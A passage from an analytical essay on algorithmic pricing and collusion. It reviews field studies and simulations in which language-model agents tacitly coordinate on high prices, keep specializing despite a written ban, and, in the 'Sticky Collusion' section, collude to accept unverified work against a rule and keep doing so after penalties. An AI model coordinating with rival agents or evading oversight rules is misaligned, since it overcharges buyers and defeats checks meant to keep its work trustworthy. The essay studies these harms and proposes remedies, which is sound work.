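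Better forecasting doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should also help a station that has no competitor or is the only one to adopt. Wholesale costs don't explain it either, since the margin already excludes them. But a break in a station's pricing doesn't show which vendor's program it installed. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, raise the possibility that a shared vendor acted as the hub for the stations using its software.

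In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2025) found that online sellers cut their prices by 16.9% when they began using repricing tools, and market prices initially fell by 9.7%. Vendors then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. If a product's price changed by both market averages, it would end up 0.6% above where it started. The strategies were still rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

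A seller could have adopted a tool when it did for another reason, such as a new price war, and a before-and-after comparison may not completely remove that influence. The purpose of resetting is much clearer. Vendors designed it to lead competitors' prices upward, so they can hardly call that effect unforeseeable.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied US apartment rents from 2005 to 2019. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it. The software might help each landlord respond faster to demand, or it might maximize its users' combined profit. In a boom, both would mean higher rents and more empty apartments. In a recession, faster responses should lower rents and fill apartments,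 and this happened in users' buildings between 2008 and 2010, compared with similar buildings nearby.

The evidence for coordination comes from comparing neighborhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Faster responses alone would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The number of buildings using a different vendor's program made no significant difference. Because shared cost increases could produce a similar pattern, Calder-Wang and Kim also modeled renters' demand in ten cities and tested different assumptions about how landlords set rents. The rents were better explained by assuming that users of the same program maximized their joint profits, but not by assuming that users of different programs did.

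They estimate that this added $25 a month to the average rent. Across the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that comes to $1.26 billion a year, although they report about $1.5 billion. They had no access to the software and don't claim to have detected an act of coordination.

Pooled data might also change rents without coordination, by giving each landlord a better idea of demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, but their work is preliminary. A PYMNTS article draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, who point out that even a landlord acting alone may keep an apartment empty in the hope of renting it for more later. They add that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, because competitors have no room for tenants who leave over a higher rent.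 The small estimate of $25 is therefore compatible with full coordination.

These studies are good evidence that pricing software can raise prices. They provide much less evidence about cases like Harrington's booksellers, whose separate programs learn to coordinate by themselves. The rental evidence suggests coordination among users of the same program, and human vendors designed the resetting strategies. The German stations are the closest match, but some or all of them may have shared a vendor. None of the studies covers language-model agents.

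### What a deployer could predict

Keppo and colleagues varied who competes with whom in a simulated market built by Calvano and colleagues, where two sellers would each charge 1.47 if they competed. Most of the agents ran on a version of the open DeepSeek-R1 model. They had to learn about demand from their own sales, and the researchers told each agent in its prompt how much to value future profit. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

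| Sellers | Price | Increase over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
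| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that coordination is fragile when agents differ or there are many of them. The figures for larger markets support this less than they seem to, because the percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The increases over those prices are 46%, 23% and 15%. The five agents' prices also never settled, and the 1.51 figure for them is the average of the lowest price on offer in the final round.

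Three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three shops would charge. They may have worked out this price from their sales, but copies of one model also often choose round numbers like 2.00, as Lee's opening prices showed.

Differences between agents offered less protection against high prices with another model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, and 42% above it when the two agents had unequal data. Both mismatched pairs charged more than the matched DeepSeek agents did.

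A deployer knows its own model and prompt, and can usually count its competitors. It generally doesn't know which agents they use, how much weight those agents give to future profits or what data they receive. In two-seller markets alone, prices ranged from about 30% below the competitive level to 57% above it depending on such details, so a deployer can't predict its own market's price from these experiments. But a negligence rule requires only that a serious risk be predictable, and it is, particularly if the deployer has only one or two competitors and they are likely to use similar agents. In the earlier example, a test that cost 200 was worth running if the risk was above about 8%.

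A good result against simulated rivals is weak reassurance, because the real competitor may use a different pricing program. The deployer can get better evidence once the agent is running. By trying a few small price changes, the deployer may find from its own sales records, as in a regret audit, that a lower price would earn more. A duty to check for this regularly is therefore easier to defend than a duty to predict how two unknown programs will interact.

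Finding a gap doesn't give the deployer a reason to close it. In one simulated market, a short-sighted agent charged 1.60 and its patient rival charged 1.65. By the demand formula, the short-sighted agent's owner would earn about 0.30 per round, compared with 0.33 when two patient agents both charge 1.80. A court should not count that lost profit as a cost of taking care, because the profit comes from overcharging buyers. Otherwise, deployers that gained more from coordination would be easier to excuse.

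### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest precaution is an instruction in the prompt. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, two patient agents lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04. Their cost was 1, so each would have earned only about a tenth of what sellers earn when they compete. Without the instruction, two short-sighted agents had charged almost the same price, 1.05. The model may therefore price too low whenever it isn't trying to protect future profit. A firm would probably remove the instruction if it lost that much profit.

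A longer prohibition did worse in another market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents, acting as competing firms, decide how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its competitor. The study tested whether the firms would divide the market, each concentrating on its cheaper product. It included 90 simulations without any rule and 90 with a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output.

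In another 90 simulations, a program enforced published rules. It monitored the firms' output and issued a warning when it detected signs of coordination. It could then take 35%, 75% or all of a firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspend the firm. The share of runs rated as severe collusion was 50% with no rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a prohibition doesn't reliably bind agents that are trying to maximize profit.

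Enforcement worked largely by correcting firms after they had misbehaved. The program took action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in all. Like Kaplow's fines, these deter a firm only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from coordinating. In the two-seller book market, a fine of 35% of a seller's profit of 36 would be 12.6, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain of 4 if the seller expects a fine in about one round out of three.

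But the ratings measure specialization and concentration, not what buyers pay. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output of that product. Competing firms would each make 46.7 units of the product they can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other, for a price of 63.3. In the earlier study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, firms often made about 80 and 5. This would count as severe collusion under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' thresholds, yet the price would be only 57.5, so buyers would be better off than under competition. The enforcing program also told firms to diversify, so their ratings improved partly because they followed a hint about what it was measuring.

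A firm told not to restrict its output may respond by making more of its cheaper product, which raises the specialization score but lowers the price. This might explain why GPT-5-mini seemed to obey a ban in one experiment but not in the other, where its average rating on a scale from 0 to 4 worsened from 2.93 to 3.60. Until someone checks the firms' output in each round, the written ban's poor result is good evidence that agents kept specializing, but weaker evidence that they kept overcharging.

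### Stopping coordination that has already formed

When a deployer discovers coordination late, removing its original cause may be more effective than punishing it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's code. A rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing its complete log, but the log was always too long to send, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. The reward usually favored accepting. The paper counted it as collusion when both agents accepted anyway, and for each of three models it studied 15 pairs that had begun to collude.

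The table shows how often both agents still accepted after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

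A correct verdict earned 10 points, so with the penalty, an agent could never expect to earn more by accepting than by rejecting. Most agents kept accepting anyway. Erasing only part of their memory usually didn't stop them either.

Replacing one colluding agent didn't solve the problem while the reward continued. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, the new agent joined in the collusion within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, whereas two new agents started colluding in only 2 of 15. Q-learners, by contrast, lose most of their coordination when paired with an unfamiliar partner.

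Cahyono then changed the channel so that complete logs could get through, and gave one agent faulty work to send. The experienced agents could now follow the rule and nearly always did, accepting the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

"Collusion" is a strong word for agents that relied on summaries because nobody had given them a way to obey. It is also uncertain whether coordinated prices would persist in the same way. Cahyono tested two market settings, but new agents there had no habit of competing to return to, so the tests couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from ordinary inertia.

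The experiment suggests that a deployer that corrects a pricing agent's prompt should also clear the agent's saved plans and then check the prices it charges. The underlying cause is harder to remove in a market, because two booksellers earn more when both charge 6 than when both charge 4, and neither can erase the other's memory.

### Who is best placed to prevent it

A marketplace can change sellers' incentives without touching their software. According to Keppo and colleagues, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that a platform can destabilize collusion by steering demand toward cheaper sellers. Suppose both booksellers charge 6 and the marketplace promises to move three sales from the more expensive shop to the cheaper one. Seller A could then charge 5.25, sell 10.5 books and earn 55.1. Its immediate gain from undercutting B would be 19.1, compared with 4.5 without steering.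 But steering could also make a price war more damaging, strengthening the threat that keeps prices up, so the marketplace should test the overall effect.

Marketplaces see every seller's price and often its sales, but they don't always want lower prices. At a price of 4, the two shops together take in 64, and at 6 they take in 72. A marketplace that keeps a percentage of revenue earns more when they coordinate. If it charges a fixed fee per book instead, it earns more at the lower price, because the shops sell 16 books rather than 12. Schwartz expects marketplaces to supply safe pricing tools because they profit from more sales, but that incentive depends on how they charge and on whether sellers and shoppers can easily go elsewhere.

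Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied sellers whose algorithms handle both prices and advertising. They found that a platform could raise its own profit by adjusting its commission while sellers and consumers kept their gains from the algorithms. Where shoppers found searching harder, algorithm use was also associated with lower prices. A rule that simply discouraged pricing algorithms could therefore hurt some of the buyers it was meant to protect.

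Developers and vendors can spread the cost of testing across all their clients, but a vendor can also market higher prices to clients as a feature, as the resetting strategies show. Deployers control the prompt, the data and the decision to keep an agent running, so they should keep records and respond to warning signs.

Regulators have the clearest reason to protect buyers but the least information. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and has extended its leniency policy to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These incentives can expose a vendor that knowingly coordinates its clients, but they are much less useful when two programs coordinate without anyone at either firm noticing.

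The most workable division of responsibility is probably for vendors to test programs before release, marketplaces to monitor interactions between sellers where they can, and deployers to act on evidence in their own records. A regulator would have to enforce this, with access to records and the power to impose penalties, because vendors, marketplaces and deployers can all profit from higher prices.

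### What data would settle it

The field studies couldn't control which sellers adopted pricing software or which program they chose. A marketplace could control both by finding many similar products with two sellers each, then randomly deciding which sellers receive a pricing program and from which vendor.

| Who receives a program | If it only improves pricing | If a vendor coordinates its clients | If separate programs learn to coordinate |
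|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | Prices may change | No increase from coordination | No increase from coordination |
| Both, from the same vendor | Prices may change | Prices rise | Prices probably rise |
| Both, from different vendors | Prices may change | No increase from coordination | Prices rise |

The row with different vendors matters most for Harrington's booksellers, and no existing field study cleanly tests that case. Researchers would also need each seller's costs, since better pricing can raise or lower prices without any coordination. They could then make small, random price cuts to see whether the other program punishes those cuts, and end the trial early if buyers were paying much more.

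A marketplace might not want to run an experiment that could embarrass it, but a regulator could get some of the same information by requiring vendors to record when each client turned on a program, which version and instructions it used, and what it charged. Researchers could then compare markets where competitors bought the same program with those where they bought different ones, without having to guess at adoption from breaks in gas prices or old press releases.
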